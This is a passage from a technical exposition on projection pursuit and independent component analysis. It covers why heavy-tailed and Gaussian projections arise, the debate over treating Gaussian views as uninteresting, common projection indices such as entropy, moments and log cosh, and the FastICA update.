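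Rare long points have a much larger effect. Suppose one point in a thousand is ten times longer than the rest, and these outliers lie in all directions. Whitening sets the average squared length to d, so ordinary points have squared length d/1.099 = 0.91d and outliers have 91d. E|X|⁴ is then about 9.1d², and the average excess kurtosis is about 24. The outliers contribute 9% of the variance but 91% of E|X|⁴. If they were a hundred times longer than the rest, the average excess kurtosis would be about 2,480.

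If the outliers instead all lie along one line, whitening limits their distance from the centre, because the variance along the line must be 1. Outliers that make up a thousandth of the data can lie at most √1,000 ≈ 32 away, which is the distance of an ordinary point when d = 1,000. If the remaining points have no spread along the line and are Gaussian in the other directions, the excess kurtosis is 997 along the line but averages exactly zero over all directions.

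In the example with a Poisson number of nonzero coordinates, at λ = 1 and d = 1,000, the excess kurtosis is 995 along each coordinate axis but averages about 3 over all directions. If we keep the length of each point but give it a new random direction, the average stays at about 3, and the population has the same excess kurtosis in every direction.

| Population at d = 1,000 | Average excess kurtosis over directions | Highest excess kurtosis along any direction |
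|---|---|---|
| One outlier in 1,000, in all directions | 24 | 24 |
| One outlier in 1,000, all along one line | 0 | 997 |
| Poisson number of nonzero coordinates, λ = 1 | 3 | 995 |
| The same lengths, with new random directions | 3 | 3 |

Heavy tails along a random direction therefore indicate that the lengths vary, and say little about whether the data has a special direction.

Photographs are a real example. In *Nonlinear Extraction of Independent Components of Natural Images Using Radial Gaussianization*, Lyu and Simoncelli (2009) treated square blocks of filtered pixels, from 3 × 3 to 15 × 15, as points with 9 to 225 coordinates. They applied independent component analysis, which includes whitening, and measured the kurtosis of many random projections. For comparison, they made one artificial data set with the same lengths but random directions, and another with the same distribution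 for each coordinate but with the coordinates independent.

As the blocks grew, random projections of the independent coordinates approached a Gaussian. Projections of the real blocks did not, and their average kurtosis stayed close to that of the data with random directions. This would be expected if the heavy tails come mainly from differences in vector length, since a block of clear sky gives a shorter vector than a block with a sharp edge. The kurtosis of the real blocks varied somewhat more between directions than sampling error could explain, so their directions were not all equivalent.

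### Pairs of points that are not perpendicular

When a large mean breaks the angle condition, it shifts the histogram of projections onto a direction u by the inner product of u with the mean. The shift varies with u, but the histogram can still be Gaussian around its centre.

The angle condition also fails if a few directions carry most of the variance. If the covariance matrix has eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d, a useful measure of how widely the variance is spread is the effective dimension

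(Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ².

The effective dimension equals d when all the eigenvalues are equal, and 1 when a single direction has all the variance. For centred points of roughly equal length, its reciprocal is approximately the average squared cosine of the angle between two points. In a 1,000-dimensional cloud where one direction has half the variance and the other 999 share the rest equally, the effective dimension is about 4. Eccentricity also reflects this concentration of variance. If one direction holds a fixed share of the variance, λ_max grows in proportion to d, so the bound of Dasgupta and colleagues doesn't shrink as d increases.

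Low effective dimension does not by itself make projections non-Gaussian. If the data is Gaussian, every projection is too, but the variance differs between directions. Across random directions, the variance has a standard deviation of roughly √(2/effective dimension) times its average, or about 10% at an effective dimension of 200. The shape can become non-Gaussian only if the data's distribution along the few dominant directions is non-Gaussian.

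For example, suppose the data form two clusters with centres a and −a, where |a|² = d/2, and every coordinate has independent Gaussian noise with variance ½. When d is large, nearly all the points have length about √d, so the length condition holds. But the angle condition fails, because two points from the same cluster are about 60 degrees apart and two from different clusters are about 120 degrees apart.

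Along a random direction, the two cluster centres land at about g/√2 and −g/√2, where g is a standard Gaussian value that depends on the direction. The projection's excess kurtosis is −2g⁴/(1 + g²)². It is −0.08 at g = 0.5, where the histogram has one peak, and −1.28 at g = 2, where it has two well-separated peaks. The histogram has two peaks whenever |g| exceeds 1, which happens for about 32% of directions, so a few random projections would probably reveal the clusters at any large d.

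Typical projections are also non-Gaussian when the data form a small, fixed number K of tight, equally large clusters. Two randomly chosen points belong to the same cluster with probability 1/K and are then far from perpendicular. If the cluster centres are perpendicular to one another and have length √d, a random projection shows K narrow peaks, whose positions vary with the direction and behave like K independent Gaussian draws. With a thousand clusters, the peaks approximate a bell curve, much as the corners of the simplex do.

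Dasgupta and colleagues also note that a typical projection will in many cases keep well-separated clusters apart, by a 1984 theorem of Johnson and Lindenstrauss on how well random projections preserve distances. They suggest applying their own result to each cluster separately, so that each looks like a scale mixture of Gaussians around its own projected centre. They see this as a possible use for random projection, because many clustering algorithms are easier to analyse when the clusters look Gaussian.

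### Centring, whitening and scaling to unit length

Centring removes the shift caused by a large mean and loses only the mean vector. Whitening raises the effective dimension to d, which restores the angle condition, but it discards the differences in variance between directions. In the two-cluster example, those differences reveal the clusters, because the first principal component runs through both centres.

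Whitening moves the two centres to about +1 and −1 along that component. At d = 1,000, a random direction then separates them by only about 0.06|g| standard deviations, which is too little to see in a histogram. Whitening therefore makes typical projections Gaussian in this example, even though the clusters are still 63 within-cluster standard deviations apart along the component itself.

Neither operation makes the lengths equal, but dividing each point by its length does. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) does this with the activations of language models, where a few tokens produce very long vectors. It rescales before centring and whitening, and whitening stretches some directions more than others, so the final lengths may not be equal.

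Scaling to unit length can also erase real structure. It merges groups of points that differ only in length, like those with squared lengths of 0.5d and 1.5d, which a histogram of the original lengths would separate. Scaling can also make independent coordinates dependent. In the Poisson example, a point with k nonzero coordinates ends up with 1/√k in each of them, so a coordinate can equal 1 only if all the others are zero.

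Lyu and Simoncelli found a similar effect with a gentler method, radial Gaussianization, which adjusts the lengths of whitened points to match those of Gaussian data while keeping their order from shortest to longest. For pairs of filtered pixels less than 16 pixels apart, this removed nearly all the statistical dependence, whereas PCA removed about 20% at short distances and ICA removed no more. Pairs farther apart were already closer to independent, and adjusting their lengths could make them more dependent.

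Whitened data can have Gaussian lengths without being Gaussian. For example, the corners of the cube have identity covariance and, at large d, almost the same lengths as Gaussian vectors, but they take only two values along each axis. According to *Radial-VCReg* (2026), whitened data with Gaussian lengths must be Gaussian if its distribution is elliptically symmetric, meaning that its surfaces of equal density are ellipsoids.

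Dümbgen's 2024 method leaves the lengths unchanged and scores each projection by its distance from a Gaussian mixture fitted to the data, rather than from a single Gaussian. A projection therefore does not score highly just because the points differ in length.

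## Why a Gaussian projection is taken to be uninteresting

Dümbgen's use of a Gaussian mixture as the standard of comparison is unusual, because most versions of projection pursuit treat the projections closest to a single Gaussian as the least interesting. Dayal (2011), in *A New Algorithm for Exploratory Projection Pursuit*, associates this convention with Huber's survey *Projection Pursuit* (1985), Friedman's *Exploratory Projection Pursuit* (1987), and a paper Jones and Sibson presented to the Royal Statistical Society in November 1986.

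Four arguments support treating a Gaussian projection as uninteresting: most projections are nearly Gaussian whatever the data, the Gaussian has the largest entropy of any distribution with the same variance, means and covariances fully describe Gaussian data, and mixing independent components brings a distribution closer to Gaussian. These arguments rest on different assumptions and don't all justify the same conclusion.

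### From dense views to dull ones

Friedman and Tukey wrote *A Projection Pursuit Algorithm for Exploratory Data Analysis* without an uninteresting distribution in mind. They had been studying particle-physics data whose points lay near three rods, joined in pairs, and they wanted the computer to find views along the length of a rod, in which its points pile up in one place. Tukey called this property "clottedness". Jones and Sibson described Friedman and Tukey's index as a device for revealing clusters, but Tukey denied this in the discussion of their paper.

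Jones and Sibson thought it very hard to design an index for one kind of interesting structure without bringing in others. They therefore defined the uninteresting projection first and searched for projections as far from it as possible. They conceded that such projections need not be interesting.

They also worked out which shape the older index implicitly treated as dull. On whitened data, the part of the index that rewards dense spots is roughly an estimate of ∫f², where f is the density of the projection. Among distributions with mean 0 and variance 1, this integral is smallest for an upside-down parabola,

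f(t) = 3(5 − t²)/(20√5) for |t| ≤ √5.

The index ∫f² is 0.268 for the parabola, 0.282 for a Gaussian and 0.289 for a uniform distribution. The parabola minimizes it, though nobody had chosen the parabola as the standard for an uninteresting projection. Replacing ∫f² with ∫f log f, the negative of the entropy, makes the Gaussian the unique minimum, which Jones and Sibson considered far more plausible. Huber had reached the same index independently, and Friedman and Stuetzle credit him with interpreting the original index as a kind of entropy.

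Tukey did not accept the parabola as a description of his procedure. F. H. C. Marriott, a statistician at Oxford, suggested that this was because Friedman and Tukey had counted neighbours within very narrow windows, which pick out dense spots but estimate the whole density poorly.

### Most views are Gaussian whatever the data

Marriott also objected that the justification for the new index centred on the distribution that minimises it, even though projection pursuit maximises the index. Jones and Sibson agreed that this would normally be dubious, but defended it by citing the Diaconis–Freedman effect. If most projections of high-dimensional data are close to Gaussian, most directions score near the minimum and a high score is exceptional. Nicola Loperfido's 2024 lecture slides, also titled *Projection Pursuit*, still give this reason for seeking non-Gaussian views.

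The argument is sound as a claim about evidence. If a view is almost certain to look Gaussian with or without clusters in the data, then seeing a Gaussian view barely changes the odds that clusters exist. For example, the cube and the cross-polytope look almost the same along random directions at d = 1,000.

However, this argument applies only in high dimensions. Jones and Sibson illustrated their method with six measurements on each of 74 flea beetles, and in six dimensions typical projections can still be far from Gaussian. For example, the corners of a six-dimensional cube have an average excess kurtosis of −0.75 along a random direction, compared with 0 for a Gaussian. The argument also implies that the typical shape is uninformative whether or not it is Gaussian. When the points have very different lengths, the typical shape is a scale mixture of Gaussians, so a single Gaussian is no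 longer the natural standard.

The theorem also doesn't imply that the exceptional directions are meaningful. Suppose someone types several extra zeros into one value in a table of 10,000 rows. After whitening, the direction that isolates this row can have an excess kurtosis close to 10,000. Such a direction is extremely rare in high dimensions, but it reveals only a typing error. Rarity is weak evidence that a direction is meaningful, because the directions within 60 degrees of an arbitrary vector are just as rare as those within 60 degrees of a cube's axis.

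A Gaussian projection can be informative, and the theorem does not imply otherwise. The heights of adults of one sex are roughly Gaussian, so a direction in a table of body measurements that corresponds to height would look Gaussian too. It could still be the most useful direction in the table for predicting weight, but a histogram of the projection alone would not show that relationship.

In *Kurtosis-Based Projection Pursuit for Matrix-Valued Data*, Radojicic, Nordhausen and Virta (2021) draw a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same theorem. They combine it with a maxim they quote from Huber, "Gaussianity is noise", and infer that projection pursuit has little information to find in high dimensions. But the theorem limits only the share of directions that are non-Gaussian, not the number of separate ones or how far their projections are from Gaussian. For a d-dimensional cube, for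 example, the projections onto all d axes are strongly non-Gaussian, but these axes are hard to find. Radojicic and colleagues make the search easier for images by considering only directions built from one vector for the rows and one for the columns. For 64 × 64-pixel images, this reduces the free parameters from 4,095 to 126.

### The largest entropy for a given variance

The entropy argument doesn't depend on the dimension. Let f be the density of a projection and φ the Gaussian density with the same mean and variance. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, ∫f log(f/φ), is the average amount by which log f exceeds log φ at points drawn from f. It is zero when the two densities are the same and positive otherwise.

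The logarithm of φ is a constant minus a multiple of (t − μ)². Its average depends only on the mean and variance, which f and φ share, so it is the same under both. The divergence therefore equals the entropy of φ minus the entropy of f, which is the negentropy. This is the average log-probability lost per point by describing the projection with φ instead of f. When the negentropy is zero, the mean and variance describe the projection completely.

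J. T. Kent pointed out this connection in the discussion and used it to put Jones and Sibson's scores on an absolute scale. For the beetle data, he estimated twice the divergence to be 0.02 along the second principal component and 0.36 along the direction the search reached when started from that component, which separates one of the three species from the others.

The weakness of the entropy argument is that it depends on fixing the variance. If we instead fix the average absolute distance from the mean, the Laplace distribution has the largest entropy. If we require the values to lie in a given interval, the uniform distribution has the largest entropy. Variance is the natural choice for whitened data, but standardising the data differently would make a different distribution the uninteresting one.

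J. C. Gower, who opened the discussion, argued that the uniform distribution is "also pretty uninteresting", and that perhaps any distribution with a single peak is. G. A. Barnard added that the uniform is the better standard for data collected by looking through a "window" at a wider set of points. For example, stars scattered evenly across a telescope's field of view have a clear non-Gaussian outline, but the telescope determines that outline.

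Jones and Sibson accepted that other standards were possible. They conjectured that different indices would give broadly comparable results, with occasional important differences, and mentioned colleagues who were considering a method that treats every single-peaked distribution as uninteresting. Later work partly supports the conjecture. Dayal reports that Naito built an index in 1997 that measures departures from elliptical symmetry, and that Nason used the heavy-tailed t-distribution as the standard in 2001. Both found structure similar to that found by the Gaussian-based indices. *In Search of Non-Gaussian Components of a High-Dimensional Distribution* adopts Jones and Sibson's strategy of defining only what is not interesting, and notes that its method could treat Laplace-distributed directions as uninformative instead of Gaussian ones.

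Dayal's explanation for these results is that real data are far from all such standards, so a search that moves away from any of them has a fair chance of finding whatever structure is present. If so, the success of Gaussian-based indices is weak evidence that the Gaussian is special.

### Nothing beyond means and covariances

In the encyclopedia entry *Projection Pursuit*, Stuetzle notes that if the whole data cloud is Gaussian, so is every projection, and a search for non-Gaussian views finds nothing. Stuetzle considers this the right outcome because the mean and covariance matrix completely specify a Gaussian distribution, and simpler methods can already extract them.

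Conversely, if every one-dimensional projection of the data is Gaussian, the data must be Gaussian, so non-Gaussian data must have at least one non-Gaussian projection. This is because all the one-dimensional projections of a random vector x together determine its distribution, as Harald Cramér and Herman Wold proved in 1936. The distribution of x is determined by its characteristic function, which gives the average of exp(i v·x) for every vector v. If v is written as a length t times a unit vector u, this becomes the average of exp(i t u·x), which depends only on the projection of x onto u.

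This reasoning supports whitening the data before the search. Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani objected that whitening is a procedure for Gaussian data, and so seems contrary to the spirit of projection pursuit. Jones and Sibson replied that whitening removes the Gaussian aspects of the data to make the non-Gaussian ones clearer. K. V. Mardia proposed first testing whether the whole cloud is Gaussian. Such a test rejected the Gaussian for a well-known set of iris measurements but not for a set of cork tree measurements, so he saw no point in searching the cork tree data. Jones and Sibson thought a preliminary test practical only for very large data sets.

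The Cramér–Wold theorem does not establish how far from Gaussian the least Gaussian projection must be. Suppose each point has d coordinates whose absolute values come from independent standard Gaussian draws, and whose signs are random except that the number of negative coordinates must be even. Half of the 2^d possible sign patterns never occur, yet any d − 1 of the coordinates are independent and Gaussian.

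At d = 3, every scatter plot of two coordinates is exactly Gaussian, but the projection onto (1, 1, 1)/√3 has a skewness of 0.59, so a search could find that direction. At d = 20, the characteristic function of every one-dimensional projection is within about 0.00005 of the Gaussian one. Sampling error would hide a difference that small unless the data had hundreds of millions of points. Yet the product of the 20 coordinates is positive for every point. A cloud whose projections are all nearly Gaussian can therefore still have structure that linear views are poor at showing.

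### Mixtures of independent parts

None of these three arguments gives a reason to expect a non-Gaussian direction to correspond to anything in particular. Such a reason requires an assumption about how the data arose. Suppose the coordinates z₁, …, z_d are independent with variance 1, and zᵢ has excess kurtosis κᵢ. The projection Σuᵢzᵢ onto a unit vector u then has excess kurtosis

Σuᵢ⁴κᵢ,

of which the cube's −2Σuᵢ⁴ is a special case. Since Σuᵢ⁴ is at most 1, no mixture has a larger excess kurtosis, in absolute value, than the most extreme of the parts. Negentropy behaves in a similar way. By a classical inequality that goes back to Claude Shannon, the negentropy of the mixture is at most Σuᵢ²Jᵢ, where Jᵢ is the negentropy of zᵢ. This is a weighted average, so it cannot exceed the largest Jᵢ.

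Mixing independent components moves their distribution toward the Gaussian. Independent component analysis (ICA) therefore looks for the least Gaussian directions, each of which should lie along one of the original components.

The argument that mixing components makes them look more Gaussian relies on the components being independent. For example, let g be a standard Gaussian value and let s be +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of g. The coordinates g and sg are both Gaussian and are uncorrelated, but they always have the same absolute value, so the points lie on two lines that cross at the origin. The projection onto (1, 1)/√2 mixes the two coordinates and is strongly non-Gaussian. It is zero for half of the points and √2·g for the rest, which gives an excess kurtosis of 3. When the components are dependent, the most non-Gaussian direction may still reveal structure, but it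 need not be one of the components used to build the data.

### The most interesting projection

D. L. Banks and G. A. Young complained that Jones and Sibson had defined an uninteresting projection but not an interesting one. They proposed that the interesting case was a projection that puts half of the data at +1 and half at −1. They therefore argued that a good index should respond to separate bumps in the histogram and not to heavy tails or asymmetry.

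Their proposal would change which views a search returns. For example, an index that uses the size of the excess kurtosis scores a few distant outliers far higher than a two-point split. Whether that is a fault depends on the purpose, since someone sorting beetles into species wants bumps, while someone looking for instrument failures wants outliers. Jones and Sibson deliberately kept outliers among the features of interest, and in reply to Banks and Young they again pointed to the bump-hunting method that their colleagues were considering.

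The beetles show how loosely the entropy score can follow usefulness. When Jones and Sibson used the species labels to choose a direction, they obtained a view that separates all three species, with a score of −1.43. The label-free search also stopped at a view that they described as showing little of interest, and its score was −1.43 too. The best view that separated a single species scored −1.32. (With their amount of smoothing, a Gaussian would score about −1.50.)

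Gower traced the low score of the three-species view to its symmetry. If three narrow clusters are equally large, whitening places their centres at the corners of an equilateral triangle. One projection shows all three clusters, evenly spaced, and another shows one cluster on its own and the other two on top of each other. Both have an excess kurtosis of about −1.5, but the first has no skewness and the second has a skewness of about 0.71. The negentropy of the second is higher by (2/3)·log 2, or 0.46, so an entropy index gives a higher score to the view in which only two clusters are visible.

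The choice of index can reverse this ranking. J. Rodney Jee studied three equal Gaussian clusters in a plane using two indices that only a Gaussian minimises, the entropy index and the Fisher information ∫(f′)²/f, which is large when the density has steep slopes. The projection with three peaks had the highest Fisher information but the lowest entropy index. Two indices can therefore agree on the least interesting shape and still disagree on the most interesting view, which supports Marriott's complaint. Jones and Sibson answered that it is important to collect enough high-scoring views to understand the structure, and not to rely on the single highest. This is reasonable when someone can look at each view, as they could with the beetles.

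### A benchmark chosen by the user

Dayal concludes that no fixed distribution can define what is uninteresting, because interest depends on what the user already knows. His example is RANDU, a random number generator from the 1960s. Its output should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. But if we plot each successive group of three numbers as a point in a cube, all the points lie on just 15 parallel planes.

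Both the cube and the planes are non-Gaussian, and it is hard to predict which of them a Gaussian-based index will find. Dayal cites an experiment in which the entropy index found the planes when the density estimate used little smoothing and the cube when it used more. Anyone who knows that the numbers came from a random number generator expects the cube, so only the planes are new information, but a Gaussian-based index does not account for that expectation.

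In his alternative, the user supplies a second data set with the same d variables and searches for directions in which the two differ most. This benchmark might be data from an earlier study or one subgroup of the current data. If neither is suitable, the user can create a benchmark by shuffling each column of the current data separately, which preserves the distribution of every variable but destroys the relations between them.

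Dayal compares the two projections using the spatial distribution function, which is the average of (x − t)/|x − t| over the data. In one dimension, each term is +1 if x lies above t and −1 if it lies below, so the function equals 1 − 2F(t), where F(t) is the share of values below t. The index is then twice the area between the graphs of F for the two projections. The same definition works for scatter plots.

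The choice of benchmark can change the result. If the data are the corners of a cube, shuffling the values within each column separately leaves their distribution unchanged, because the coordinates are already independent. The index is therefore close to zero against this benchmark in every direction, including along the axes, which a Gaussian-based index would score highest. For RANDU, shuffling keeps the cube shape but destroys the planes, as the user would want.

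This flexibility has drawbacks. Shuffling the columns gives a different benchmark if we first rotate the data, so it makes sense only when the original variables have some special status. Jones and Sibson required an index that does not depend on the choice of axes, and the Gaussian standard meets this requirement. A benchmark from an earlier study carries over any errors in that study, and the search may miss structure that both data sets share.

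### Projections that are too close to Gaussian

If the benchmark is non-Gaussian, a Gaussian projection can be the most interesting one. In *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit*, Meckes raises the related possibility that some projections look Gaussian for a reason other than the Diaconis–Freedman effect. She suggests that we might recognise them because they are "too close" to Gaussian for that effect to explain. She compares this with the central limit theorem. The distribution of a sum of k independent, identically distributed terms typically differs from a Gaussian by order 1/√k, so a sum that converges much faster must have some special property.

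As she notes, applying the idea requires a sharp estimate of how close typical projections are to Gaussian. Her theorems give only upper bounds on this distance. To call a projection too close to Gaussian, we would also need a lower bound on the typical distance. No such bound can hold for all data, because every projection of Gaussian data is Gaussian.

Even when we know how far projections typically are from Gaussian, detecting that one is closer can take a very large sample. For the cube at d = 1,000, the excess kurtosis is −0.002 along the long diagonal and averages −0.006 along random directions. The standard error of the excess kurtosis is about √(24/n) for n points, so reducing it to half of the difference would take about six million points.

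The test becomes practical when typical projections are clearly non-Gaussian. One example is the whitened cloud in which half the points have squared length 0.5d and half have 1.5d, with one coordinate replaced by independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. At large d, nearly every direction has an excess kurtosis of about 0.75, but the replaced coordinate has zero. Ten thousand points are enough to distinguish these values. A search for the projections farthest from Gaussian would rank the replaced coordinate last, but Dümbgen's mixture-based index could pick it out.

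## How non-Gaussian directions are measured and found

Searching for non-Gaussian directions by computer requires a projection index, a formula that turns the histogram along each direction into a single score. All the common indices have weaknesses. Some give a Gaussian the same score as certain other shapes, and others are hard to estimate from data. In the formulas below, u is a direction, z is a whitened data point and f is the density of the projection u·z.

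### Density and entropy

The index in *A Projection Pursuit Algorithm for Exploratory Data Analysis* is a product of two terms, S(u)·D(u). The first is the spread of the projected data, measured by a standard deviation that leaves out the most extreme values. The second is large when many pairs of points project close together. In its simplest version,

D(u) = Σⱼ Σₖ max(h − |u·zⱼ − u·zₖ|, 0),

where h is a small width that the user chooses. A pair scores h if its two points coincide and nothing if they land more than h apart. On whitened data every projection has the same variance, so D(u) does nearly all the work.

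Jones and Sibson showed that D(u) estimates ∫f² up to a constant factor. A kernel density estimate puts a bump at each data point and averages the bumps into a curve. If the bumps are triangles of half-width h, the inner sum over k is proportional to the curve's height at point j. D(u) is therefore proportional to the curve's average height at the data points. Since the points are drawn from f, this average estimates ∫f·f, or ∫f².

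A parabolic density minimises ∫f², so a search that maximises this index moves away from parabolic densities rather than Gaussian ones. If the data is parabolic along one coordinate and Gaussian in all perpendicular directions, the parabolic coordinate has the lowest index value, even though it is the only non-Gaussian coordinate, with an excess kurtosis of −0.86.

The entropy index, ∫f log f, doesn't have this problem, because only a Gaussian minimises it, but it requires an estimate of f. Jones and Sibson estimated f using Gaussian bumps with a standard deviation of n^(−0.2), which is 0.42 for their 74 beetles. They found that wider bumps hid interesting views and narrower ones produced too many uninteresting ones. Harry Joe reported that the index was sensitive to the width when the density had heavy tails. The index is also slow to compute, because each step of the search must use all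 n points.

### Skewness and kurtosis

Jones and Sibson therefore looked for an approximation that they could compute from a summary of the data. They wrote the density as f(t) = φ(t)(1 + ε(t)), where φ is the standard Gaussian density and ε is a small correction that leaves the mean and variance unchanged. The negentropy is then about ½∫φε². The simplest such correction is

ε(t) = κ₃(t³ − 3t)/6 + κ₄(t⁴ − 6t² + 3)/24,

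where κ₃ is the skewness and κ₄ the excess kurtosis. Averaged over a Gaussian, the squares of the two polynomials are 6 and 24, and their product is 0. The integral therefore gives the moment index,

(κ₃² + κ₄²/4)/12.

The weights also have a statistical interpretation. In Gaussian samples, the variance of the measured skewness is about 6/n and that of the measured excess kurtosis is about 24/n, so dividing κ₄² by 4 makes the two squared terms about equal on average. K. V. Mardia derived the same 4:1 weighting from a significance test for Gaussian data.

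A computer can calculate the averages of all products of three and four coordinates once, then use them to obtain κ₃ and κ₄ along any direction. There are 935 such averages in ten dimensions but about 42 billion in 1,000 dimensions, so calculating them in advance no longer saves work.

The approximation assumes that f is close to Gaussian, but the goal is to find projections that are not. For example, the moment index is 0.19 for a Laplace distribution and only 0.03 for a uniform one, although the uniform has the larger negentropy. Jones and Sibson acknowledged that their derivation was formal and relied on the index working in practice. It worked on the beetle data. Starting from the plane of the first two principal components, the search raised the two-dimensional version of the index from 0.90 to 2.53 and produced a scatter plot that separated the three species. The plot closely resembled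 one they had computed using the species labels, whose index was 2.36.

Outliers can dominate the moment index because it depends on third and fourth powers. John Tukey suggested whitening the data, pulling distant points inward, and whitening again before computing the index. One of his rules replaces any distance r greater than 1 (in suitable units) with 1 + log r, so a point at distance 10 moves to about 3.3.

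The absolute excess kurtosis, |κ₄|, is a simpler index. According to *Joint Use of Third and Fourth Cumulants in Independent Component Analysis* (2015), Aapo Hyvärinen and Erkki Oja were the first in the engineering literature to use it for ICA, in 1997. This index misses some asymmetric shapes. If a projection has two tight clusters that contain shares w and 1 − w of the points, its excess kurtosis is 1/(w(1 − w)) − 6. This is −2 for an even split but zero when the clusters hold about 21% and 79% of the points. The uneven split has a skewness, κ₃, of 1.41, so an index that includes skewness can detect it. *Projection Pursuit for non-Gaussian Independent Components* (Virta, Nordhausen and Oja, 2016) uses a weighted average of κ₃² and κ₄² with adjustable weights.

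### Marriott's three clusters

Skewness and kurtosis can both fail to detect clusters. Jones and Sibson had argued that real data rarely combine small third and fourth cumulants with large higher ones. Cumulants are combinations of moments that add when independent variables are added. For a variable with mean 0 and variance 1, the third is the skewness and the fourth is the excess kurtosis. F. H. C. Marriott replied that the argument was "most emphatically false" for data with several clusters. His counterexample was three Gaussian clusters, equally spaced along a line, with weights in the ratio 1:4:1.

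Suppose the cluster centres are at −a, 0 and a, with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The average squared position is a²/3, and the average fourth power is a⁴/3. The fourth cumulant is the average fourth power minus three times the squared variance:

a⁴/3 − 3(a²/3)² = a⁴/3 − a⁴/3 = 0.

The third and fifth cumulants are zero because the centres are symmetric. The spread within each cluster adds an independent Gaussian value, which changes only the variance because a Gaussian's cumulants beyond the second are all zero. The third, fourth and fifth cumulants are therefore zero however far apart the clusters are. The first nonzero cumulant after the second is the sixth, which equals −2a⁶/9.

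Changing the direction of projection does not help. If the data is Gaussian in all directions perpendicular to the line of clusters, tilting u away from that line only brings the projected centres closer together and adds more Gaussian noise. The moment index is zero in every direction, so it has no gradient for the search to follow.

The exact ratio of cluster sizes matters, but nearby ratios also give weak signals. For tight clusters, the excess kurtosis is −1.5 at 1:1:1, −0.5 at 1:3:1 and +0.5 at 1:5:1. Marriott pointed out that adding more beetles of the middle species to the three-species view would make the three peaks more obvious but reduce any moment index. Jones and Sibson accepted this as a limitation of the index but did not think it undermined the approach.

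### The log-cosh contrast

Another family of indices replaces the fourth power with a function that grows more slowly. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, approximate the negentropy of a projection y, up to a constant factor, by

(E[G(y)] − E[G(ν)])²,

where E denotes an average, ν is a standard Gaussian value and G is a function chosen by the user. G is often called the contrast function. Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, give the two standard choices as −exp(−y²/2) and log cosh(ay)/a, with a between 1 and 2. With a = 1, the second is close to y²/2 near zero and to |y| − 0.69 far from it.

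This slow growth reduces the influence of outliers. A value ten standard deviations from the mean contributes as much as about 3,300 typical Gaussian values to the average fourth power, but only as much as about 25 to the average log cosh. For any projection with variance 1, the average log cosh lies between 0 and 0.434. It is about 0.375 for a Gaussian, and generally lower for heavy-tailed distributions and higher for flat or evenly split ones.

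The table compares four measures. Each cluster in it has a standard deviation of 0.2, and every projection has variance 1.

| Shape of the projection | Negentropy | Moment index | Excess kurtosis | Average log cosh, minus the Gaussian value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.18 | 0.03 | −1.2 | +0.027 |
| Laplace | 0.07 | 0.19 | 3 | −0.036 |
| Two equal clusters | 0.92 | 0.07 | −1.84 | +0.053 |
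| Two clusters, 21% and 79% | 1.09 | 0.15 | 0 | −0.006 |
| Three clusters, 1:4:1 | 0.74 | 0 | 0 | −0.015 |

Log cosh detects Marriott's clusters weakly and the uneven pair barely at all. Three tight clusters in a ratio of about 1:2.8:1 have the same average log cosh as a Gaussian, so it misses them completely, although their excess kurtosis is −0.59. Any index that depends on the average of a single function will miss some non-Gaussian distributions, because many distributions share the same average.

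Other indices detect particular shapes. *Grand Tour and Projection Pursuit* (Cook, Buja and colleagues, 1995) describes XGobi, a program that offered eight indices, including one for projections with an empty centre and one for projections with a crowded centre. Werner Stuetzle used the empty-centre index to find two clusters he had hidden in ten dimensions.

### The search

Most versions of projection pursuit follow the same procedure:

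1. Subtract the mean from the data.
2. Whiten the data.
3. Choose a starting direction, and adjust it in small steps that raise the index until no small step raises it further.
4. Repeat from many other starting directions, and keep the distinct high-scoring views.
5. Remove the structure found so far, and search again.

Whitening can make structure harder to see, though most indices require it. Cook and colleagues give the example of points on the surface of a short, wide tube. Whitening stretches the tube lengthwise, and the hole through it becomes less visible. They preferred to run the search on whitened data, but XGobi could show the unwhitened view alongside.

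In step 3, each adjustment usually follows the slope of the index, and the computer then rescales u to length 1. Jones and Sibson started from the principal components as well as from random directions. Starting from the first three principal components of the beetle data, their search reached three views, each of which separated a different species from the others. Repeated starts led to a fairly small number of maxima.

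Jerome Friedman found that sampling fluctuations produced many minor maxima, which trapped any method that simply followed the slope. He therefore made a rough search over widely spaced directions, then climbed from the best of them. Jones and Sibson suggested that they had less trouble because they chose bumps wide enough to smooth away most of the minor maxima. But too much smoothing can also erase real clusters, as Marriott had warned. XGobi let the user watch the climb on screen and restart it from any view that looked promising.

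Step 5 prevents the search from finding the same structure repeatedly. If a view shows separate clusters, Stuetzle's encyclopedia entry *Projection Pursuit* suggests splitting the data into those clusters and searching each separately. Friedman's 1987 method instead changes the values along the direction already found so that their histogram becomes Gaussian, and leaves the values along perpendicular directions unchanged. The original direction then scores near the minimum.

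ICA usually requires each new direction to be perpendicular to the earlier ones. On whitened data, two projections are uncorrelated exactly when their directions are perpendicular, so this requirement never excludes a source in a linear mixture of independent sources. It can exclude useful directions in other data. Suppose whitening puts three equal clusters at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Projecting the data onto the line through the triangle's center and one corner separates that corner's cluster from the other two. The three such lines are 60 degrees apart, so after finding one, a search restricted to perpendicular directions cannot return either of the others.

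### The FastICA update

FastICA is the most widely used algorithm for ICA. It replaces the small steps of an ordinary climb with larger ones that need no step size. Let g be the derivative of the contrast function G and g′ the derivative of g. Each round computes

u⁺ = E[z g(u·z)] − E[g′(u·z)]·u

and then divides u⁺ by its length to obtain the new u. The averages run over the data points. For the log-cosh contrast with a = 1, g(y) = tanh y and g′(y) = 1 − tanh² y. The algorithm stops when the old and new directions agree up to sign.

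Hyvärinen and Oja derive the update from Newton's method. At a maximum or minimum of E[G(u·z)] over unit vectors, a small sideways turn of u does not change the average to first order. The gradient, E[z g(u·z)], must then point along u or directly against it, so

E[z g(u·z)] − βu = 0

for some number β. Newton's method would solve this equation by inverting the d × d matrix E[zzᵀg′(u·z)] − βI at every step. Because the data is white, Hyvärinen and Oja approximate the first term by E[zzᵀ]·E[g′(u·z)], which equals E[g′(u·z)]·I. Inverting the matrix then requires only division by a number. When the Newton step is multiplied by β − E[g′(u·z)], β cancels and the update remains.

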